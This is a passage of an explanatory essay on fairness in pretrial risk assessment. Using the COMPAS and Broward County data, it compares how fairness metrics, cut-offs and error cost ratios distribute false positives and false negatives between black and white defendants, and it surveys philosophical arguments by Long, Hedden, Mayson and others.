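Defendants and their families bear most of the harm from a false positive, and most of those defendants are poor. In New York City in 2013, 46% of people charged with non-felony offences were in jail before trial because they could not or would not post bail of $500 or less. Dobbie and Yang report that in large counties in 2009, courts held a larger share of black felony defendants (40%) than white ones (28%) on bail they had not paid.

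A risk label can add to this difference. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova considers a policy under which everyone labelled high risk receives a longer penalty than everyone labelled low risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the average gap between black and white defendants is then

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (black false positive rate − white false positive rate)

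ProPublica reported false positive rates of 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. If a higher-risk label added 30 days in jail, black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of about 6.4 more days in jail because of the label than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the label led to a welcome offer of help instead, the same gap would favour black defendants.

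A false negative harms victims, and some of the harm also falls on the officials who made the decision. There is a report of the crime, a person was injured, and a judge signed the release. Dobbie and Yang note that public outcry and demands for more detention follow when a released defendant is later arrested for murder.

No comparable event reveals a false positive. A woman who spends two months in jail and has no new arrest cannot prove that she would have avoided arrest at home, because being in jail would explain her clean record equally well. If she offends after her release, people may take it as proof that the judge was right to detain her, although the detention may have contributed to the offense. Studies based on bail rotas can show that detention harms people on average, but they cannot identify any individual defendant who did not need to be detained.

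Russell observes that unnecessary interventions are much more common than the missed cases that upset a whole community. Officials may therefore prefer many small harms, each to a different person, over one large harm that everybody notices. Because judges also consider the risk of public blame, a judge is likely to give missed cases more weight, relative to unnecessary interventions, than the same judge would defend in principle.

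### Whether liberty and safety can share a scale

Many people would reject this approach. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge a widespread view, which they associate with the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, that the state may never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. If so, no number of prevented burglaries could justify jailing one innocent person for a day. A milder objection is that liberty and safety are too different for anyone to say exactly how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

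The usual reply is that a court that uses a cut-off has already accepted some number of false positives for each false negative it avoids, whether or not anyone worked that number out. Russell makes the same point about developers who leave a software package's default error weights unchanged. In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, Yang (2017) complained that both supporters and critics of American bail had generally ignored its trade-offs.

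This reply is convincing against officials who rely on a cut-off but refuse to discuss the harm it causes. It is less convincing against someone who opposes all preventive detention. That position has the same practical effect as setting r at zero, but it rests on a right and would not change if crimes became more harmful. The reply also shows only that a cut-off implies a trade-off, which may be a bad one.

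The milder objection is partly correct, because nobody has found a precise value of r that reasonable people would have to accept. But people who disagree about the exact rate may still agree that some rates are absurd, which can be enough to reject a policy. For example, jailing the highest-risk COMPAS group for a month to prevent violence would fail the survey's test even if a violent offence were ten times as bad as the median respondent considered an aggravated assault to be.

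## What each fairness metric assumes about the cost of errors

A cost ratio specifies how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive, but not how a court should divide those errors between black and white defendants. Fairness metrics are rules for dividing them. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), these metrics differ in what they require to be equal and for whom.

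The table shows six metrics calculated from ProPublica's counts for Broward County, with scores of 5 or more treated as high risk. Because the two groups had different base rates, COMPAS could not have satisfied all six.

| Metric | What it counts | Divided by | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | People flagged | All defendants | 59% | 35% |
| Equal false positive rates | False positives | Recorded non-reoffenders | 45% | 23% |
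| Equal false negative rates | False negatives | Recorded reoffenders | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive parity | True positives | Everyone flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | Recorded reoffenders | Everyone with the same score | close to white rate | close to black rate |
| Treatment equality | False positives | False negatives | 1.51 | 0.76 |

### Harms and claims

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) worked out what someone would have to believe about harm for each standard metric to be the right one. They start with four numbers, one for each cell of the outcome table, that measure the benefit or harm to the person being judged. They then specify which people have an equal claim to be spared the harm and what a just distribution looks like. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses the same approach and also finds that the standard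 metrics are special cases. The four numbers leave out harm to crime victims, which is the main reason false negatives matter.

Statistical parity is the right test if being flagged is equally bad for everyone, whether or not they would have reoffended, and if everyone has an equal claim to avoid it. Jail fits the first condition fairly well, since a night in a cell is as bad for a person who would have reoffended as for one who would not. The second condition is harder to accept, because it makes a person's risk irrelevant. Berk and colleagues warn that a court might have to jail women who pose no danger in order to release equal shares of men and women.

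Equal false positive rates make sense if people who will not reoffend have a special claim not to be flagged, and if a wrong flag does the same harm in every group. But the harm may differ between groups. Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities. If a wrongful detention harmed a black defendant 1.5 times as much as a white defendant, equal average harm would require a black false positive rate two-thirds of the white rate, or about 16% compared with 23%.

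Equalising false positive rates also makes sense only if being labelled high-risk leads to something bad. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of re-arrest. To equalise false positive rates, the programme would have to set a higher cut-off for black people and so pay fewer of them.

The false negative rate is calculated only among people who reoffend. A false negative benefits the defendant, and equal rates give reoffenders of each race the same chance of being wrongly rated low risk. Measuring the harm to victims requires a different denominator. If a court brought both false negative rates to 35%, then on ProPublica's counts it would miss 665 black reoffenders and 338 white ones, or 18 per 100 black defendants and 14 per 100 white defendants. Mayson points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the extra missed offences could outweigh whatever black communities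 gain from equal false positive rates. To measure the burden on victims, a county would have to count missed offences per resident, which it can't do from data on defendants alone.

Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often for defendants of each race. It suits a judge who wants each flag to carry the same risk of an unnecessary detention. But it doesn't limit how many people of each race the tool flags. A tool that flagged ten white defendants and a thousand black defendants would pass if 60% of those flagged in each group reoffended.

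Calibration applies a similar comparison at every score. Baumann and colleagues can fit it into their scheme only by giving a value of 1 to anyone who reoffends and 0 to anyone who does not, whatever their score. This is a strange way to measure a defendant's welfare, which suggests that calibration is not mainly about harm to defendants.

All these metrics require equality, even when it helps nobody. A court could equalise false positive rates in Broward County by wrongly flagging another 318 white defendants. This would also catch more white reoffenders, but no black defendant would be better off. Baumann and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as choosing the rule under which the worst-off group does best, or guaranteeing every group a minimum.

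They also show how a metric with the wrong cost assumptions can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In their example, a cancer drug has side effects that are more common in a minority group. A year of untreated cancer is as bad as losing 0.4 years of healthy life, and a year with the side effects is as bad as losing 0.8 years. So the drug helps a patient, on average, only if the patient's chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. If the hospital already treats everyone above that threshold, treating a larger share of the minority group means giving the drug to people it will probably harm.

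### Treatment equality

Treatment equality, which Berk and colleagues defined, requires the ratio of false positives to false negatives to be the same in each group. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, a ratio of about three to two. Among white defendants, it made 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, or about three to four.

Berk and colleagues call this ratio of counts the "cost ratio", though it differs from r, which compares the costs of the errors. They reason that a tool built to avoid a costly error will make fewer errors of that kind. In their hypothetical parole data, the tool makes 200 false positives and 400 false negatives among men, so they infer that it treats a false positive as twice as costly as a false negative. By the same reasoning, COMPAS treated a false positive as 1.3 times as costly as a false negative for white defendants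 but only two-thirds as costly for black defendants.

That would be a serious charge, but the counts cannot support it, because they also depend on the base rate p:

false positives / false negatives = (FPR / FNR) × (1 − p)/p

If the false positive and false negative rates had both been 35% for each race, the ratio of false positives to false negatives would have been 0.94 for black defendants and 1.54 for white defendants, and the apparent bias would have changed direction. COMPAS also used a single cut-off, and black and white defendants with scores near it had similar re-arrest rates. Moving the cut-off slightly would therefore have exchanged one type of error for the other at about the same rate in both groups.

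It is hard to say what view of the cost of errors would justify treatment equality as a test. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that Berk and colleagues do not specify its underlying principle. One possible rationale is that false positives harm a group's defendants, false negatives harm their neighbours, and the ratio between the two should be the same in each group. But a tool would pass this test even if it made ten errors of each kind in one group and a thousand of each kind in another group of the same size.

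*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) lists a test called "cost ratio parity", which checks whether the relative costs of false positives and false negatives are the same for each group. This requirement is more sensible, but counting errors is a poor way to check whether it is met.

Confusing costs with counts can affect how people build tools. Mayson describes a pilot project in Philadelphia whose stakeholders decided that missing a new arrest for domestic violence was ten times worse than wrongly predicting one. Berk's team designed the tool to produce ten false positives for every false negative, which is a different target. In Broward County, for example, a cut-off of 2 produces about nine false positives per false negative but corresponds to an r of only about 3.

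Equalising the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups can also widen other gaps. In a study of young offenders by Berk, which Mayson summarises, a tool built only for accuracy predicted re-arrest for 17% of white juveniles and 33% of black juveniles. After Berk equalised the ratio, those figures became 10% and 29%. The false positive rate fell from 16% to 8% for white juveniles and from 28% to 22% for black juveniles, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 14. Under statistical parity instead, the tool made 5.25 false positives per false negative among white juveniles, and 1.85 false negatives per false positive among black juveniles.

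*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four models for treatment equality and reported that all except logistic regression violated it. The test could detect a gap in only one direction. Logistic regression had a gap in the other direction, with a test statistic of 5.52, which would have been significant in a two-sided test.

### When one cost ratio justifies the same labels

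Predictive parity has a more direct connection with costs. For all defendants together, following COMPAS's labels was cheaper than flagging nobody or everybody when r was between about 0.63 and 2.2. A court that sees only the label can calculate the same limits for each race. Following the label is the cheapest policy when

FP/TP < r < TN/FN

For black defendants the limits are 805/1,369 = 0.59 and 990/532 = 1.86. For white defendants they are 349/505 = 0.69 and 1,139/461 = 2.47.

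| Cost ratio r | Cheapest policy for black defendants | Cheapest policy for white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.59 | Flag nobody | Flag nobody |
| 0.59 to 0.69 | Follow the label | Flag nobody |
| 0.69 to 1.86 | Follow the label | Follow the label |
| 1.86 to 2.47 | Flag everyone | Follow the label |
| Above 2.47 | Flag everyone | Flag everyone |

Any single ratio of false-negative cost to false-positive cost between 0.69 and 1.86 justifies the same labels for both races. These ratios correspond to probability thresholds between 35% and 59%.

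This range has a narrow band on either side in which the policy that minimises cost differs by race. At r = 2, for instance, a court that saw only labels would minimise cost by flagging every black defendant but only the white defendants labelled high risk. Among people labelled low risk, 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, which is above the 33% threshold for flagging, while the 29% rate for white defendants is below it. Beyond these bands, the label does not change the best decision for either race. Correcting the follow-up error would raise all these limits on r.

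If people with the same risk label had the same re-arrest rate in both groups, the narrow bands would disappear. Judges who disagreed about r could then still agree that the label should have the same consequences for both races. This is a good argument for equal predictive values for someone who must act on the label. It does not rebut ProPublica's objection, because the gap in false positive rates is the same at every value of r for which following the label does the least expected harm.

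### The argument that a metric is a value judgement

Writers on COMPAS often conclude that choosing a fairness metric is a value judgement. A fuller version of the argument has three premises.

1. A cut-off implies a cost ratio.
2. A fairness metric selects which errors count as wrongs, and which people to compare.
3. The data do not determine the right cost ratio or the right selection.

The conclusion is that choosing a cut-off and choosing a metric are both value judgements.

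The first premise restates the threshold rule, and it is true if "implies" refers to consequences rather than intentions. It does not require adding up welfare, because a decision-maker who gives special weight to the right not to be detained still has to set a threshold, and that threshold implies a trade-off.

But often nobody has chosen the ratio. Russell found that a validation study of a youth risk tool in Hennepin County does not mention false positives or false negatives. A cut-off set this way may not reflect anyone's values, but it still needs a justification that includes what the errors do to people.

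Mayson supports the second premise with the old point that treating like cases alike requires first deciding what makes them alike. Two job applicants are alike in the relevant sense if they have similar skills, not if they both like mint chocolate chip ice cream. Requiring equal false positive rates means treating people as alike if they turn out to have the same outcome, while using a single cut-off means treating them as alike if they have the same estimated risk.

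The third premise is also sound, since the Broward County counts cannot be used to rank the measures calculated from them. Combining several measures into a single number does not help, because someone must choose the weights. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) combines two measures of accuracy with a measure of equal opportunity, and finds that COMPAS has the greatest overall value when all the weight is on equal opportunity. But a weighted average is always highest when all the weight is on the measure with the highest number, and these measures use different scales, so the result does not show that COMPAS is fairer than it is accurate.

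The data also reflect earlier choices. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that developers make an implicit value judgment when they decide what a tool should predict.

Even so, the conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, because the purpose of an activity might settle a choice that the data leave open. Mayson argues that this is true of risk assessment. Its purpose is to estimate risk, so people are relevantly alike if they have the same risk. Mayson considers it incoherent to group them by outcome, because nobody knows the outcomes at the time of the assessment.

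This argument is persuasive about what makes a good estimate of risk, but it doesn't settle whether the state should detain people on the basis of that estimate, or whether doing so has fair effects even if the estimate is accurate. Mayson accepts that some people may want to reject crime prediction altogether, and thinks they should argue for that openly rather than indirectly through a fairness metric. Mayson also allows that deciding whether a given risk is "high" may require a normative judgement.

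The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that choosing a metric or cut-off affects who is harmed and so requires reasons about harm and fairness. The argument works with that premise. The choice can be a value judgement without being arbitrary, because some of the reasons for a metric can be bad.

### How far metrics encode costs

Most fairness metrics, unlike cut-offs, do not contain a cost ratio. For example, a court could satisfy equal false positive rates with a rate of 5% in both groups or 50% in both. Under the conditions that Baumann and colleagues derive, this metric requires a wrong flag to make some difference to a non-reoffender, and the same difference in each group, but the size of the difference does not matter.

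*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) separates the choice of fairness requirement from the weighting of errors. It starts from the usual aim of minimising false positives and false negatives, requires equal false negative rates across groups, and says that the relative weight of the two errors needs its own justification. Changing the weights moves the cut-offs but does not change the requirement.

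A fairness metric cannot fix r, the harm of a false negative divided by that of a false positive, but with a given tool it can limit how r varies between groups. In the sample that Flores and colleagues analysed, white defendants had a false positive rate of 22% at a cut-off of 5. To bring the rate for black defendants down from 42% to 22%, a court would need a cut-off of about 7 for them. It would then release black defendants with a score of 6, about 56% of whom had a new arrest, which makes sense only if r is below 0.8. It would also flag white defendants with a score of 5, which makes sense only if r is above about 1.1. Equal false positive rates are therefore compatible with any general view of how bad the errors are, but in Broward County a court could not achieve them while applying the same r to black and white defendants near the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that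 constraints of this kind would also increase violent crime by released defendants.

The claim that metrics encode costs is hardest to defend for calibration, because calibration concerns what a score means. A weather forecaster can be well calibrated without judging how bad it is to be caught in the rain, and a court can likewise use a calibrated score with any value of r.

A court needs calibration to apply its chosen costs evenly. Long imagines a tool on which a score of 8 means an 80% chance of re-arrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants. A court that detains everyone at 8 or above has a threshold of 80% for one group and 60% for the other. In effect, it treats the wrongful detention of a white defendant as four times as bad as a missed reoffender, and that of a black defendant as only one and a half times as bad. Calibration does not assume particular costs,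 but without it a court can weigh errors differently for each group without noticing. Calibration is also not enough for fairness. Long notes that a calibrated tool may still be needlessly inaccurate, and that people could select one precisely because it leaves a certain group worse off.

Another objection is that a metric may be evidence of unfairness rather than a definition of it, just as a high temperature is evidence of illness rather than the illness itself. Long argues that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of miscalibration or different base rates, and are therefore a reason to examine how a decision was made. If we read ProPublica's figures this way, choosing a metric looks more like choosing a diagnostic test, and the facts can show which test is more informative.

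This objection correctly shows that we can't infer people's values from the metric they report, since an auditor can publish false positive rates without believing that they ought to be equal. But the auditor still needs a view of what unfairness is before deciding which gaps are symptoms of it. The auditor must also decide how large a gap should trigger an investigation, which means weighing false alarms about bias against missed cases.

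### Whether ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about costs

Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe proposed a cost ratio between false positives and false negatives in the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica complained about both kinds of error, and highlighted white reoffenders whom COMPAS had labelled low risk. Northpointe defended its choice of measure by pointing to what a practitioner knows when reading a label. The record therefore does not support the occasional claim that the two sides disagreed about which error is worse, with ProPublica more worried about false positives and Northpointe more worried about crime.

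Agreeing on how bad each error is would not have ended the dispute. If both sides had considered the two errors equally bad, COMPAS's labels would have done less total harm, for both black and white defendants, than labelling everyone high risk or everyone low risk. ProPublica could still have objected to the gap between false positive rates of 45% and 23%. If the two groups had had the same distribution of risk, ProPublica and Northpointe might have disagreed strongly about r, but the argument would have been about where to put the cut-off rather than about racial bias.

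The COMPAS dispute was mainly about how errors should be distributed between groups. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue that the debate was bitter partly because it was unclear how people were assessing fairness.

ProPublica looked at the average burden on people who did not reoffend, and Northpointe looked at the chance of error for each person flagged. This can fairly be described as a disagreement about whose costs should be equal, but that uses "costs" so broadly that it means only that they disagreed about fairness. It also obscures the difference between deciding how errors should be distributed and deciding how many are acceptable. A county could adopt ProPublica's standard and still not know whether to aim for a false positive rate of 5% or 45%.

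The relative weight of false positives and false negatives mattered in one part of the dispute, the argument over whether to count Medium scores as high risk. Nobody in that argument said how many times worse one error was than the other, and the question did not depend on the defendants' race.

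## One cut-off for everyone, or one for each group

To equalise false positive rates in Broward County, a court would have to release some black defendants with the same scores as white defendants it detained. Many people would call that discrimination, even though its purpose is to remove a racial disparity. With one cut-off for everyone, defendants with the same score get the same treatment, but black defendants who would not reoffend are more likely to be in jail than white defendants who would not. The choice between one cut-off and separate ones depends on how each would affect crime and liberty, and on whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

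### The single-threshold theorem

Corbett-Davies and colleagues judge a policy by the violent crimes it prevents, minus an amount, c, for the burden of each detention. With no other requirement, the best policy is to detain everyone whose chance of violent reoffending is at least c. Race does not appear in this threshold rule, so every group faces the same threshold.

They then add a fairness requirement and work out the best policy that meets it. Statistical parity, the simpler case, requires a court to detain the same share of each group. If that share is 30%, the court prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of black defendants and the riskiest 30% of white defendants. The least risky person detained will usually have a different chance of reoffending in each group, so the groups face different thresholds.

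The proof for equal false positive rates needs another step. Suppose a court equalizes the rates but detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing riskier ones. It could release ten detainees who each have a 10% chance of reoffending and instead detain fifteen people who each have a 40% chance. On average, nine people in each set would not reoffend, so the group's false positive rate stays the same, but the court now prevents six crimes instead of one. Because c is less than 1, the five extra crimes prevented outweigh the five extra detentions. A swap like this improves any policy that does not use a threshold within each group. The best policy with equal false positive rates therefore has one threshold per group, and the thresholds will match only by coincidence.

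Part of the theorem is nearly self-evident. Adding a requirement can never improve the best available result, so a fairness rule can only worsen that result or leave it unchanged on a measure that gives fairness no value. The more informative part is that when the rule does worsen the result, it does so by making the court hold equally risky people to different standards.

The theorem also assumes that c is the same for everyone. If detention did more harm to black defendants, so that c was 0.3 for them and 0.2 for white defendants, maximising utility would require thresholds of 30% and 20%. Long accepts different thresholds for this reason, but points out that the harm of each error justifies them, not base rates.

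### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much crime the fairness requirements would allow, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained their own model instead of using the COMPAS scores. It predicted violent re-arrest within two years from everything in the data except race, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. Adding race did not improve the model.

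Every policy in the test detained 30% of defendants, to match the share with COMPAS scores of 5 or higher. The researchers split the data at random 100 times, each time fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest. The table compares each requirement with a single threshold.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
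|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The court would detain about 1,010 of 3,377 defendants. To equalize false positive rates, it would have to jail about 140 people whom a single cut-off would release, and release the same number of riskier people.

The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later re-arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. In this group, the rate for black defendants is 2.3 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 2.1 times for COMPAS's violence scale in ProPublica's analysis. The disparity is therefore not peculiar to COMPAS, since it was no smaller under a slightly more accurate model from researchers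 with no commercial stake.

The 7% figure for equal false positive rates applies only to a test that fixed the number of detainees, so each black defendant released meant jailing a less risky white defendant. A county could instead raise the threshold for black defendants only and detain fewer people. That would allow more crime but spare some people jail, and the table does not include this option. The estimate also assumes that arrest records accurately reflect crime, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* disputes that fairness must involve so large a trade-off.

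### Why error rates differ under the same standard

The gap in error rates under a single threshold is an example of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everybody, including people far from the threshold, so they can differ widely between groups held to the same standard.

Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 25% chance of reoffending. Two groups have the same number of people just above that cut-off and the same number just below it, but the second group also includes 1,000 people who pose almost no risk.

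| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 2% chance | 0 | 1,000 |
| People with a 20% chance | 400 | 400 |
| People with a 30% chance (detained) | 400 | 400 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 280 | 280 |
| All people who would not reoffend | 600 | 1,580 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 18% |

The extra 1,000 people account for the whole difference. Including them does not make anyone else in Group 2 less likely to be detained by mistake, and Group 1 is no worse off without them. Police could even lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more of its harmless members, which would not treat the group more fairly.

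In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants who scored 7 on COMPAS were arrested again. A court with a cut-off at 7 would have applied much the same standard to both races at that score, regardless of their error rates.

The gap does harm even if the court applies the same standard correctly to everyone. Nearly half of the people in Group 1 who would not reoffend are in jail, and their families and neighbours live with the consequences.

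### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that someone could design calibrated estimates to discriminate. Suppose that 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and that a judge detains anyone with at least a 30% chance of reoffending. A risk assessment tool uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of reoffending, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, because a fifth of the people with a score of 20% reoffend, whatever their race. The judge uses the same threshold for everyone, but detains the black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants.

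The trick resembles redlining, in which American banks assessed loan applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their finances, so creditworthy people in minority areas could not borrow. The judge's tool also discards information, but about a group the judge wants to protect rather than exclude.

A designer could hide the trick better by adding random noise to one group's risk estimates and then refitting them to the outcomes. The new scores would be calibrated but bunched around the group's average, below the threshold. An outsider with only scores and outcomes could not tell whether somebody had added noise or whether the group contained people whose risks were harder to distinguish. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had done this deliberately. Carelessness could have the same effect, though, so they recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its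 results.

The AUC is more useful here than it was for detecting a fixed racial penalty. A tool that gave every white defendant the same score would have an AUC of 0.5 for white defendants, no better than chance. COMPAS had equal AUCs for the two races, which is some evidence that its scores were about equally informative for both.

### Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair

Long thinks that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and argues for this with an example about marking essays. A lecturer teaches two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the lecturer gives are correct.

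| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to A papers | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student who wrote an A paper in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the lecturer would have marked his paper the same way there, and a B would have had the same 20% chance of being wrong. Long argues that if a higher error rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to another group, they have no complaint that the procedure was unfair to them as members of that group.

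The example doesn't explain why the lecturer misjudged A papers so much more often in Section 2. If every A paper had the same chance of getting a B, the two rates would be equal, so the A papers in Section 2 must have looked more like B papers. Filbert would gain nothing by switching sections with the paper he actually wrote. But a student who knew only that they would write a typical A paper for their section would be much better off in Section 1.

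The same distinction matters in Broward County, where black defendants who did not reoffend had higher average scores than white defendants who did not. A black defendant has no reason to think that COMPAS would have given a white defendant with the same answers a lower score. But someone who knew only that they would not reoffend, and not what their record would look like, would prefer the white defendants' 23% chance of a high-risk label to the black defendants' 45%. Long's argument holds a person's record fixed, so it cannot address a complaint about why black and white defendants who do not reoffend have such different records.

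The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness describes a view of this kind from Grant (2023). People from disadvantaged groups often have features that predict bad outcomes, such as an address in a poor neighbourhood, and those who are low-risk have trouble proving it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The complaint is serious, but it concerns the evidence available to the court, and changing the threshold is only one possible remedy.

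Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates leads to absurd recommendations. To equalise them, the lecturer would have to raise some grades in Section 2 or lower some in Section 1, simply because more papers in Section 2 deserved a B. Long thinks fairness gives the lecturer not even a weak reason to do so.

Long suggests that equal rates appeal to us because of a different kind of case. Suppose an organiser knows that 50 men and 100 women are all suitable for a caving trip, but has only 120 places. A fair lottery gives each person a 20% chance of being left out, so the rate of wrongful exclusion is the same for men and women. A court can't hold this lottery because it doesn't know which defendants are harmless. It can equalise the rates only by moving thresholds, which increases the total harm from errors if the thresholds were already right.

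Long does allow false positive rates to matter indirectly. When many harmless members of a community are already in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage than the last, which would justify a higher threshold for detention. On this view, a court might have good reason to detain fewer black defendants, as COMPAS's critics at ProPublica would like, but the reason would be the size of the harm rather than the gap in false positive rates.

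### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical tests of fairness and rejects all but calibration as necessary conditions. He describes an obviously fair prediction procedure and checks which tests it fails.

Everyone in the example receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the procedure uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other procedure could predict better, and this one doesn't use the room in its predictions.

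| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positives per false negative | 3 | 1 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain these gaps. The gaps arise because most coins in Room A are easy to predict, while those in Room B have close to even odds. Hedden concludes that if the procedure is perfectly fair, a tool can fail every test in the table without being unfair to anyone because of their group.

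In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Heitz and colleagues reply that predictions of human behaviour differ from the coin example in a way that matters morally. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a tool like COMPAS judges a person from data about other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues therefore think a test that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they make the more modest claim that the tests remain relevant and "might even be necessary" for some widely used systems.

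Hedden's paper contains a partial answer. In a variant of the coin-flip example, the tool predicts reoffending and can use any features, even ones that people acquired through injustice. If the tool is calibrated and people then go to the two rooms at random, it may still fail the tests, but Hedden maintains that it doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

Randomly assigned rooms are a poor model of race, however. If the 3,283 non-reoffenders in ProPublica's counts had been split at random into groups of 1,795 and 1,488, the gap between their false positive rates would rarely have exceeded 4 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points. A gap that large means the groups differ in ways that affect the score, and the causes of those differences may be unjust. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression behind it and influences both people's features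 and their behaviour. One counterexample is still enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it is much less useful for judging whether the gap in Broward County was acceptable.

Other philosophers make that history part of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone (2023) hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. COMPAS ranked black and white defendants about equally well, so it is not obviously unfair by this standard.

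In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes comparing pairs of people who are alike except for race. This removes the effect of differences in their records, but those records are much of what the critics of COMPAS object to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, doubt that anyone can separate race from the features that go with it.

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should carry the same evidence for every group. Hu (2025) objects that a score calibrated for black and white defendants will be miscalibrated for some other pair of groups unless it predicts perfectly. This is a fair objection to the idea that a score can mean the same thing for everyone, but a court may reasonably care more about race than about an arbitrary division of defendants.

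### Unequal errors as evidence

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives is worth comparing across races. A court should weigh the two errors in the same way for black and white defendants, and a difference in the ratio is a reason to suspect that it does not. Hellman does not claim that the difference is itself unfair, because a group's ratio also depends on its base rate.

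In Hedden's coin example, Rooms A and B have equal base rates and everyone faces a threshold of 50%, but Room A has three false positives for each false negative, while Room B has equal numbers of each. A difference in the ratio between groups could therefore come from the weights given to the two kinds of error, the base rates or the spread of risk within each group.

In Broward County, the ratio of false positives to false negatives was about twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. On Hellman's view, that would have been a good reason to investigate, but the suspicion of unfair treatment has little support because both groups had the same cut-off and similar re-arrest rates near it.

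Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that an auditor can inspect an algorithm's threshold directly. That isn't possible with a judge who decides case by case, so Hellman's ratio may be more useful as a clue about human decisions than about algorithms. Using it this way requires recorded outcomes for the people the judge released and estimated outcomes for those the judge detained.

### Levelling down

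Equalizing error rates between groups can leave everyone worse off. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show this for diabetes screening in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using survey and laboratory data on 18,000 American adults. They assume that screening benefits patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5% and is a net burden for those below it. When that threshold is used for every group, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

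A health service could bring both error rates to 0.7% by lowering the testing threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients. This would harm members of both groups and help neither group, because some white patients would have tests that were more trouble than they were worth and some Asian patients would miss tests they needed.

Detention is a less clear case, because the person who bears the burden is usually not the person who benefits. Raising the threshold for black defendants helps those it keeps out of jail, at some risk to the public. Lowering the threshold for white defendants jails more of them without releasing any black defendants. Both changes bring the false positive rates closer together, but the charge of levelling down applies only to the second.

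Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues more broadly that most definitions of bias reflect what the decision-maker wants, such as profit, and neglect the interests of disadvantaged groups. Kasy would rather measure how automated decisions change welfare between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' utility counts detention as a harm and is not a measure of profit. But it adds all the harms together, so a policy can score well even if most of the burden falls on one race.

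### The minimax alternative

Minimax fairness avoids levelling down by making the worst-off group as well off as possible, without requiring the others to match it. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, designed a method for training such models. It works like a game between a learner and a regulator:

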